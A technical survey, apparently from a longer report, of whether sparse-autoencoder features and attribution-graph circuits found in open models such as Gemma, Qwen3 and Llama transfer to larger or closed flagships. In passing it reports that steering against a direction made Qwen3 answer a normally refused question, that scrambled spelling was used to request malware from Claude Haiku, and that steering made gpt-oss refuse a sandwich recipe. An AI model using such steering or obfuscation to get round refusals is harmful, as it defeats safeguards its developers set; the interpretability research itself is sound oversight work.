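A latent from a Gemma dictionary matters for Gemini only if Gemini represents the same property. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, linked a direction for unknown names to refusals in Gemma 2. Gemini may have such a direction, but applying Gemma's dictionary to Gemini would not find it.

A dictionary works only on activations with the right length and coordinates. Even Gemma 2 2B and 9B have activations of different lengths, with 2,304 and 3,584 entries. Coordinates differ between separately trained models because they are largely arbitrary. Rotating a model's whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the outputs practically the same.

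### Three ways to compare features

The simplest method ignores directions and compares when latents fire. Researchers run the same text through both models, record every latent's activation on every token, and look for the best partner for each latent i of model A among the latents j of model B:

r_i = the maximum over j of corr(f_i of A, f_j of B)

Suppose a latent in A has activations of 0, 2, 0 and 4 on four tokens. A latent in B with activations of 0, 1, 0 and 2 has a correlation of 1 with it, because scale doesn't affect correlation. A latent with activations of 0, 4, 0 and 2 fires on the same two tokens but more strongly on the other one, and its correlation is only 0.64. Two latents therefore match when they fire on the same tokens with similar relative strength, and researchers must choose how high a correlation to require. They also need a dictionary for each model, so a latent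 may lack a match because of a flaw in either dictionary. If the models use different tokenizers, researchers can compare them only at points where both have just finished the same stretch of text.

Stitching compares the activation spaces directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between a small model A and a larger model B:

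T↑(x_A) = P↑ x_A + b↑

T↓(x_B) = P↓ x_B + b↓

Training lowers the squared error between each mapped activation and the other model's real activation on the same token. A further term penalises the maps if applying one after the other does not lead back to the starting point. The matrix P↑ then carries any direction d from A to P↑d in B. To carry a whole SAE across, one maps B's activation down, applies A's SAE, and maps the result up again. These steps combine into a new SAE for B:

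W_enc′ = W_enc P↓ and b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

W_dec′ = P↑ W_dec and b_dec′ = P↑ b_dec + b↑

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, a 90-degree rotation turned the activation (1.3, 1.6) into (−1.6, 1.3), and no latent fired. A stitch would learn to undo the rotation. Latent 3's encoder direction would change from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), and its value would again be 2.06. Stitching counts a feature as matched if its direction, once mapped into model B, does the same job there, such as detecting the same property or steering the output in the same way. The method needs no dictionary for B, but it can only find features that a linear map connects.

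The third method is the two-model crosscoder from the first section, in which each latent has one activation but a separate direction in each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify latents by the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

Lengths of 0.9 in A and 1 in B give Δ = 0.55, and lengths of 0.1 and 1 give 0.95. Minder and colleagues count features with Δ from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those with Δ above 0.9 as exclusive to B. So a crosscoder match means that one firing pattern helps reconstruct both models' activations about equally, even if the two directions differ.

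### A base model and its chat version

The most closely related models are a base model and the chat model that its developer trained from it. The chat model inherits the base model's weights and therefore its coordinates, so researchers can try the base model's SAE on it without first learning a map between the two models' activations. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the middle layer of each version, then applied each SAE to the other version. The table gives their results on the chat models' activations for ordinary text.

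| Chat model | FVU, its own SAE | FVU, the base model's SAE | Delta loss, its own SAE | Delta loss, the base model's SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 1 2B | 0.21 | 16 | 0.06 | 6.99 |

In Mistral, the SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well on the tuned model as one trained on the tuned model itself. In Qwen, the base model's SAE left more variance unexplained but disturbed the tuned model's predictions less. In Gemma 1, it failed completely, probably because Google's tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

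These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of tokens and occur mostly at the start of a text. Including them raised the FVU of the borrowed Mistral SAE to 0.68. Training that SAE on 5 million more tokens lowered its FVU to 0.35, close to the result of training a new SAE on 800 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether individual latents kept their meaning.

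Later work suggests that how well SAEs transfer between versions of a model depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On the tuned version, SAEs trained on the base version behaved almost identically to SAEs trained on the tuned version itself, except at the deepest layer tested. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) relies on this continuity. It applies the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to versions of Gemma 3 1B finetuned on four tasks and treats any change in a latent's activation as a change in the model. This is a reasonable way to detect changes in existing features, but a fixed dictionary has no latent for a feature that finetuning created.

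Crosscoders can learn such latents, but they can also invent differences. Minder and colleagues trained one with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and 3,176 latents appeared to belong only to the chat model. Most of these were artefacts. In some cases the penalty had shrunk the base direction to zero although the base model had a weaker version of the feature. In others the crosscoder had split one shared feature into two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty is

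f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

so a shared latent that fires at 1 with two directions of length 1 costs 2. Two separate latents that each fire at 1 with one direction of length 1 also cost 2, and the loss gives no reason to prefer the shared one.

To detect these cases, the researchers measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that makes β f(x) d_chat best fit those activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. BatchTopK crosscoders did much better on this test because they limit the number of active latents, and two separate latents take up two places in that limit where a shared one would take up one.

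The surviving latents included ones for false information, for personal questions asked of the model, and for several kinds of refusal with different triggers. Instruction tuning seems to leave most features unchanged and to add or change some that matter for safety. Qwen-Scope covers mostly base models, so its dictionaries may lack latents for some of the properties people most want to study in a chatbot.

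### Pruned copies

Developers also make compressed copies of a model, for instance by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the main matrices of Gemma 2 2B. They used Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. On the residual stream at layer 12, the original Gemma Scope SAE left 13.3% of the pruned model's variance unexplained, compared with 11.7% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. For attention outputs, the figures were 19.8% and 14.1%. They also used the SAEs to try to change one attribute of a city or a Nobel laureate without changing others. On the residual stream, the SAE trained on the pruned model did better for cities, and the original did better for laureates.

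The pruning method makes a large difference. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that removing 30% of the weights of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda raised the official SAE's FVU from 0.267 to 0.283, while removing the 30% with the smallest values raised it to 0.369. In Gemma 3 1B, Wanda at 50% raised FVU from 0.011 to only 0.024. Delisle and Tan showed that massive activations can make total FVU very low in this model, so this apparently near-perfect transfer may hide larger changes in the rest of the activation.

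Neither study covers quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The pruning results would help a developer reuse a flagship's dictionary on a pruned version of the same model. They are weak evidence about Gemma and Gemini, because a pruned copy keeps the original model's coordinates, and nobody outside Google has reason to think that Gemma shares Gemini's.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

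Models of different sizes from one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, but each represents its activations in its own coordinates. Chen and colleagues tested their stitches by running the first layers of one model, mapping the activations into the other model's coordinates, and running that model's remaining layers. The table gives the error at predicting the next word.

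| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models still predict text, so a linear map preserves much of the information that later layers use. Chen and colleagues read this as support for a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share features even when they differ in size. But only one of the six combinations, which starts in GPT-2 small and finishes in GPT-2 medium, performs about as well as the smaller model on its own, and the other five do worse. Going up from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the direction that corresponds to moving from an open sibling to a flagship, raised the error by 39% over the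 9B model's own.

SAEs transferred from the smaller model to the larger one did better than random SAEs but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. In the Gemma pair, the transferred SAEs left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for SAEs trained on the larger model. Part of this gap is unavoidable because latents from the smaller model's 2,304-dimensional space can read from and write to only a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, whatever map is used. The transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training, and in the Pythia pair they reduced the computation needed for a good SAE by 30–50%.

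Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, had earlier combined correlation matching with a comparison of geometry. They paired latents by their activations, then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. They then measured how well linear maps could align the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

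For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the score was 0.70, while random pairings of the same latents scored 0.009. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between directions within each model, gave only 0.195. The high score therefore describes a selected minority of latents whose directions a flexible map can align, and does not estimate how many features the two models share.

Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, two generations from the same developer. Groups of latents for emotions and for people scored 0.60 and 0.66, far above random pairings. Latents for countries scored 0.39, which was not clearly better than chance with only 21 pairs. The model pairs in their main results share a developer and a tokenizer, although the paper's title refers to language models in general.

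### Different architectures and developers

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia 160M with a similarly small model of a different architecture, Mamba, which has no attention and carries information through the text in a running state. Both models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus, and use the same tokenizer. The correlation between a Pythia latent and its best match in Mamba averaged 0.74.

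The researchers compared that number with two baselines. Matching against another Pythia model with a different random seed gave 0.76. Matching two SAEs for the same Pythia model gave 0.81, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the SAEs themselves. Changing the architecture lowered the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The researchers found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of latents. Matching latents also sat at similar relative depths, so a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers typically matched one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

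*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses four base models of about a billion parameters, each from a different developer: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of latents. In half of the training steps, the four models jointly determine which latents are active, and in the other half one model determines this alone. Another loss term trains each decoder to also reconstruct its model's activation from the other models' latent activations. The table shows the paper's results converted to FVU.

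| Model | Separate SAE | Shared dictionary, used alone | Shared dictionary, latent activations from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.258 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.265 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.188 | 0.205 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.132 | 0.179 | 0.217 |

The last column averages over the three other models, with the active latents selected jointly across all four. The strengths of those latents in a different developer's model are alone enough to reconstruct about three quarters of the variance in these activations. This reconstruction was better than the best affine stitch for all twelve pairings. It is the most direct evidence so far that unrelated models represent much of the same information.

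However, the training rewards agreement, so some of the similarity may come from the dictionary rather than the models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and also run a test in which latents are selected separately for each model. The latents' activations in different models were still correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. Descriptions written once for the shared latents scored about as well as descriptions for separate SAEs, though only among latents whose descriptions passed a clarity test.

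Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, worked with larger, tuned models and tested whether shared latents could transfer a behaviour from one model to another. They took a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic, so that it flatters the user and agrees too readily. None of the 131,072 latents in their crosscoder closely resembled this direction; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. They picked the shared latents closest to it in Llama and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen3 8B, weighted by similarity. Adding the resulting direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. Their main demonstration consists of example replies, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works, but sycophancy is the kind of property that people would want to carry over to a flagship.

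### Features that match and features that don't

More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues found that these pairs are mostly very simple and fire on single tokens, such as a particular prefix, digit or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents for the same theme often responded more strongly to different examples of it, as in the pair above with a correlation of 0.64, so a moderate correlation does not rule out a shared feature. Latents with very low correlations were mostly uninterpretable.

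The previous sections described random networks whose latents also scored fairly well on interpretability, because the text itself has structure. Any two models that read the same tokens could therefore have matching latents for those tokens even if they process them differently, which somewhat weakens the high averages as evidence of shared features.

Chen and colleagues similarly distinguished structural latents from semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but changing the content, such as turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. A latent for the last comma in a list fires on both versions and counts as structural, while a latent for food fires on only one and counts as semantic. Between GPT-2 small and medium, structural latents carried over fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to carry over either very well or hardly at all.

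Steering directions also transferred unevenly between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Directions that make the model answer in a given language transferred for some languages but not others, and transferred better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

Jiralerspong and Bricken had to change the crosscoder to find features that one model lacks. The usual loss favours latents that help reconstruct both models, so nearly every latent keeps some direction in each. They set aside exclusive partitions of 5% of the latents and fixed those latents' directions in the other model at zero. Because the experimenter chooses the number of exclusive latents, that number does not measure how different the models are.

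As a check, they carried exclusive directions across with a separately trained stitch, steered both models, and had another model rate how alike the results were. Several directions had no similar effect in the second model:

- In Qwen3 8B, one direction controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Pushing against it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses.
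- In Llama 3.1 8B, another produces claims of American superiority.
- In gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, one direction controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political differences, but not the copyright one. They found another Communist Party latent in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3 8B, so this is not an independent replication. Some of the other latents appeared in only some training runs, and most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

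Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature "exclusive" to Qwen when Llama has no direction that a linear map connects to it and that has the same effect on Llama's answers. Llama may well still contain information about the Chinese government's positions. This distinction matters for safety because two models can represent the same concept and use it differently.

Crosscoders can also report too many shared features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard loss overestimates shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially. Some latents were classified as shared based on the lengths of their vectors, even though those vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. All Gemma 3 models are dense, so a comparison with a mixture-of-experts flagship would face this problem.

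### From an open sibling to a flagship

The case for shared features between a sibling and its flagship is fairly good on average. Pythia and Mamba learned similar latents from the same text despite their different designs, and even models from four separate developers share most of what a small dictionary can reconstruct. A sibling probably has more in common with its flagship than those models have with each other. If the sibling was distilled from the flagship, it has also learned to imitate the flagship's outputs, although none of these studies compares a distilled model with its teacher.

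But the average is a poor guide to any particular feature. Suppose a feature for deceiving the user appears on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens. It then accounts for about 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 of the total variance. If the flagship lacked it, the FVU of a stitch or a shared dictionary would hardly change. Counting matches has the same weakness. If 95% of the 262,144 latents in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary had partners in Gemini, about 13,000 would have none, and the deception latent could be one of them.

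Features for refusal, persona and political stance might be less likely than most to match across models, because they depend more on how a developer tunes its models. The features that match best are simple or structural. The copyright direction in OpenAI's open model had no counterpart in a model from another developer, but an OpenAI flagship may have one, because the same company decides how both should respond. However, separate tuning could have made the two OpenAI models differ, and outsiders rarely know how similar the tuning was.

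A feature found in many unrelated models is more likely to exist in a closed flagship than one found only in Gemma. Lan and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues that found directions for refusing harmful instructions in 13 open models. It would be surprising if a flagship that refuses such requests had nothing similar, but this inference doesn't extend to the exact inputs that trigger it or the steps that follow.

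Differences in size weaken the inference further. The largest gap in the stitching experiments was between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these comparisons has about 20 billion. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. If so, many of a sibling's features may exist in the flagship, but the flagship also has features that no dictionary for the sibling could contain. A search of Gemma 3 that finds no latent for some dangerous skill would then be poor evidence that Gemini has no such feature.

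Outsiders can't settle these questions with the methods above, because a service that returns only text doesn't provide the necessary data. Correlation matching requires the flagship's latents, and stitching and crosscoders require its activations for each token of the same text run through both models.

The developer, by contrast, could run a comparison with modest compute. If a flagship's activations had 10,000 entries, the two matrices of a stitch to Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376, would contain about 108 million numbers. A single SAE on Gemma 3 27B with 262K latents contains 2.8 billion. In another method, Ognev and colleagues keep a trained dictionary fixed and attach a new model to it by training only that model's encoder, decoder and biases, so the existing descriptions of the latents still apply. A developer could attach its flagship to a public dictionary this way and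 report which latents fire on the same text, without releasing the flagship's weights.

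## Do circuits found in a small model reappear in a larger one?

Matching features don't guarantee a matching circuit. Suppose two models both output "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and both have latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin. In model A, the Dallas latent activates the Texas latent, which activates the Austin latent. In model B, the Dallas latent activates the other two directly, and the output doesn't depend on Texas. The latents fire on the same tokens in both models, so correlation matching would pair them despite the different circuits. An intervention that replaces Texas with California in the activations would reveal the difference, because it would change model A's output to "Sacramento" but leave model B's unchanged.

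In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's closed, lightweight production model at the time. Swapping in the California latents made the model answer "Sacramento", so it uses the intermediate step. It also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so it is a mixture of models A and B.

### Building and testing an attribution graph

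The researchers found the Texas step with an attribution graph, the map of influences between latents introduced in the first section. Reconstruction errors appear in the graph as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues build on the transcoder method of Dunefsky and colleagues, so an arrow's strength is again the source latent's activation times a weight. In the newer method, the weight sums the contributions of every path from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, so an arrow can run from one token to another.

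A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the arrows' signs and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If R is the matrix of rescaled arrows, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

B = R + R² + R³ + … = (I − R)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose "Austin" receives 3 from Texas, 1 from Dallas and 1 from an error node, or shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Texas receives 4 from Dallas and 1 from another error node, or shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The influence of Dallas on "Austin" is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, and that of the errors is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The replacement score is the share that traces back to the prompt, here 0.68.

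Pruning then removes the nodes with the least influence. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and one that prunes less left 236. Researchers group latents with similar roles by hand, because a graph may contain several latents for Texas that do the same thing.

The last step is to intervene on the real model. Part of the result is nearly automatic. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine the arrow between two directly linked latents, so suppressing the source has to weaken the target. The test is more informative about whether the effect continues to later latents and the output as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the replacement model and the real model in the same way. One layer later,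 the two had changed in similar directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### Where the graphs fail

Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one can't be traced any further back. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed latents for refusal but not what had activated them.

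Freezing attention hides other steps. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" then appears again, a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to a latent for the text after option B, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was right. Lieberum and colleagues had earlier studied multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla, a closed Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

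Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. So a circuit missing from a graph may still be present in the model.

The type of dictionary also affects the graph. With single-layer transcoders, a graph for the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" had a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged them into latents in layer 1. The resulting graph was easier to read, but it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other over several layers.

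The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a worse case. Suppose A causes B in one layer and B causes C in a later one. A single CLT latent that detects A can write both B and C, because its outputs reach all later layers. This takes one active latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it, and the resulting circuit shows A causing C directly instead of through B. The post demonstrates this in a small logical model with a known circuit and reports preliminary signs of it in real language models.

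Two circuit graphs may differ because they were built with different dictionaries. This matters when comparing Haiku with open models, because most of the open circuits below come from single-layer transcoders or neurons. A joint review of such work by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups gives an example from a single model, GPT-2. Goodfire used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. It found latents that respond only to a narrow range of years, which differs somewhat from the picture in an earlier circuit analysis of the same task.

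### Recalling facts and translating

The review also covers the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B. The small model activates latents for Texas, then latents for saying "Austin", and like Haiku it also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) cites this as a sign that circuits can generalise across model families and sizes, since Claude is vastly larger. The resemblance is judged from graphs, so it is weaker evidence than the same California swap in both models would be.

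Older evidence supports the same view. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in the Pythia models through training and across model sizes. According to Ameisen and colleagues' summary, many published circuit analyses are consistent across both.

A circuit can keep the same overall structure while its components become more general. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the latents for "opposite" with latents for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time.

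A broader measure of overlap between languages is the number of latents active on both a paragraph and its translation, divided by the number active on either. By this measure, Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. A researcher who found separate English and Chinese circuits in a small sibling could therefore be wrong to expect the same separation in the flagship.

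### Addition

The most detailed comparison between Claude and open models is of how they do addition. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, one set of latents estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. The second set includes what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table latents, such as one that fires when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The two sets combine to give 95.

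Suppressing the latents for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so this explanation is incomplete. Anthropic's 18-layer research model has similar but less precise families of latents. It solves 98.6% of these problems, while Haiku solves all of them.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the same parts in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. It reports neurons for the sum's last digit and tens digit, as in Haiku. It also reports neurons for the sum's remainder after division by numbers other than 10, including one that tracks whether the sum is odd or even. These results can't be artefacts of a transcoder because they didn't depend on one.

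There is also a theoretical reason to expect an intermediate step like the lookup table. A transcoder latent applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. If g(x, y) is that sum for the problem x + y, and each number contributes separately, then

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

A latent for "the sum is 5" needs both terms on the left to be above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the latent would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. A single latent therefore can't compute the sum from the two numbers without an intermediate step, however large the transcoder is. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the gated neurons in models like Llama, which multiply two values computed from their input, so the lookup tables in a graph may partly come from the transcoder's design.

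Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence for a geometric account of addition, in which models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into many separate latents, and note that a graph shows how a model computes 57 + 39, not how it computes x + y in general. Two models could therefore share a geometric method without their graphs revealing it, because each graph would be made of different lookup latents.

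Both Haiku and Llama reuse their addition circuits outside arithmetic. In Haiku, the latent for 6 + 9 also fires in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 gives the year of publication. Replacing that latent with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses one base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. However, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares the 100 most important neurons for addition with those for subtraction, digit by digit, and finds an overlap of only 9% to 20%. Finding one arithmetic circuit in two models is therefore little evidence that they share others.

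### How Claude plans a rhyme

Planning ahead depends much more on the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where latents for the sound of "grab it" activated latents for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the latents for those two words and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

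The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" latents promoted latents for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents made Haiku write a line that led to "habit". When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

Researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either Claude Haiku doesn't always plan, or its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lacks latents for some of the words.

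### How planning changes with size in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in open models. They call it planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). Reading a future word off the activations isn't enough, because a model that always wrote the same word would pass that test.

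The study used single-layer transcoders for five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the main task, the model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose between "a" and "an", it must already represent the word "accountant".

| Qwen3 models | Choice of article | Latents for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always "a" | Seldom active |
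| 4B and 8B | "An" in some of the right places, more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model gets "an" wrong |
| 14B | "An" in over 80% of the right places | Many active, whether or not it gets "an" right |

The researchers set the planning latents to zero where a model had chosen correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing them made "an" less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which a model can get right by default. Multiplying random latents didn't help.

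The planning latents act partly through other latents that promote "a" or "an". When the researchers froze all the other latents, boosting the planning latents hurt as often as it helped. So a model needs both the latent for "accountant" and the link between it and the article. Such a link also matters in a second task. Models below 14B could work out that one dog was left, but they failed to use that number when choosing the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog". Results were weaker on a Spanish task that required choosing between "el" and "la".

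Claude does something similar with the articles "a" and "an". In the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a researcher on the Claude study describes an example left out of the paper. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude chooses "astronomer" before writing "An".

Rhyming couplets showed a larger gap. Hanna and Ameisen had each Qwen3 model complete couplets from 985 first lines. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When most of the second line had been written, latents that detect the approaching line end made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound, such as "-ayed".

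To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme latents at the end of the first line and inserted latents for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match, which counts as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. The model found a word with that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered lines had done little to prepare for it.

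The 70% for Haiku and the 40% for Qwen3 aren't directly comparable, because one experiment inserted particular words and the other inserted sounds. A more informative difference is that Haiku rewrote the rest of the line to suit its new ending, while Qwen3 mostly did not.

The largest models showed hints of something closer to Haiku's method. Some of the 14B model's graphs contained latents for a specific word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used latents like these to steer the models on 100 story openings, some continuations included a fitting phrase, more often in the larger models. But such latents appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results were sensitive to steering strength.

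These experiments do not show a single model size at which planning begins. A model may plan for "an" but not for a rhyme because it has to choose the right article far more often in training. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect planning to develop separately for each task, through different circuits, rather than as one general ability. The gap between Haiku and Qwen3 may not be due to size alone, since the two models were also trained differently and Anthropic has not published Haiku's size.

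### Reasoning training and mixtures of experts

Many flagships have been trained to reason at length before answering, usually with reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this training could encourage planning. In ordinary pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect its next prediction. A model that learns from its own text has to continue from whatever it wrote, including any mistakes. If they are right, a flagship could plan more than an open base model of the same size.

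Circuit tracing has so far been easier on models without reasoning training. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built attribution graphs for individual reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They chose an ordinary instruction-tuned model because reasoning models search and backtrack, which can obscure what happens in a single step.

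They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using measures of the graph's shape, such as the number of active latents and how densely they connect. On arithmetic it reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that didn't use graphs. On the GSM8K maths problems, the figures were 0.70 and 0.63. The signs of an error differed strongly between kinds of task. If mistakes in logic and arithmetic produce different graphs within one model, a general signature of faulty reasoning is unlikely to carry over to another.

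Mixture-of-experts models add another obstacle, because all the open models compared in this section are dense. The simplest way to extend the method would be to freeze the router's choice of experts along with the attention patterns, but this would not explain why the router chose those experts. A mixture-of-experts flagship could share a sibling's circuit up to the router and then send different inputs through different experts.

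### When an open sibling lacks a circuit

The circuits found in both small and larger models handle simple, common tasks. Two-step recall looks much the same in Gemma 2 2B and Haiku, and Llama 3.1 8B shares important parts of Haiku's method for addition. A flagship probably has some version of both, perhaps alongside shortcuts or more general latents that its open sibling lacks. But choosing "an" to fit a planned word became reliable only at 14 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family, and planning a whole line around its last word appeared clearly only in Haiku.

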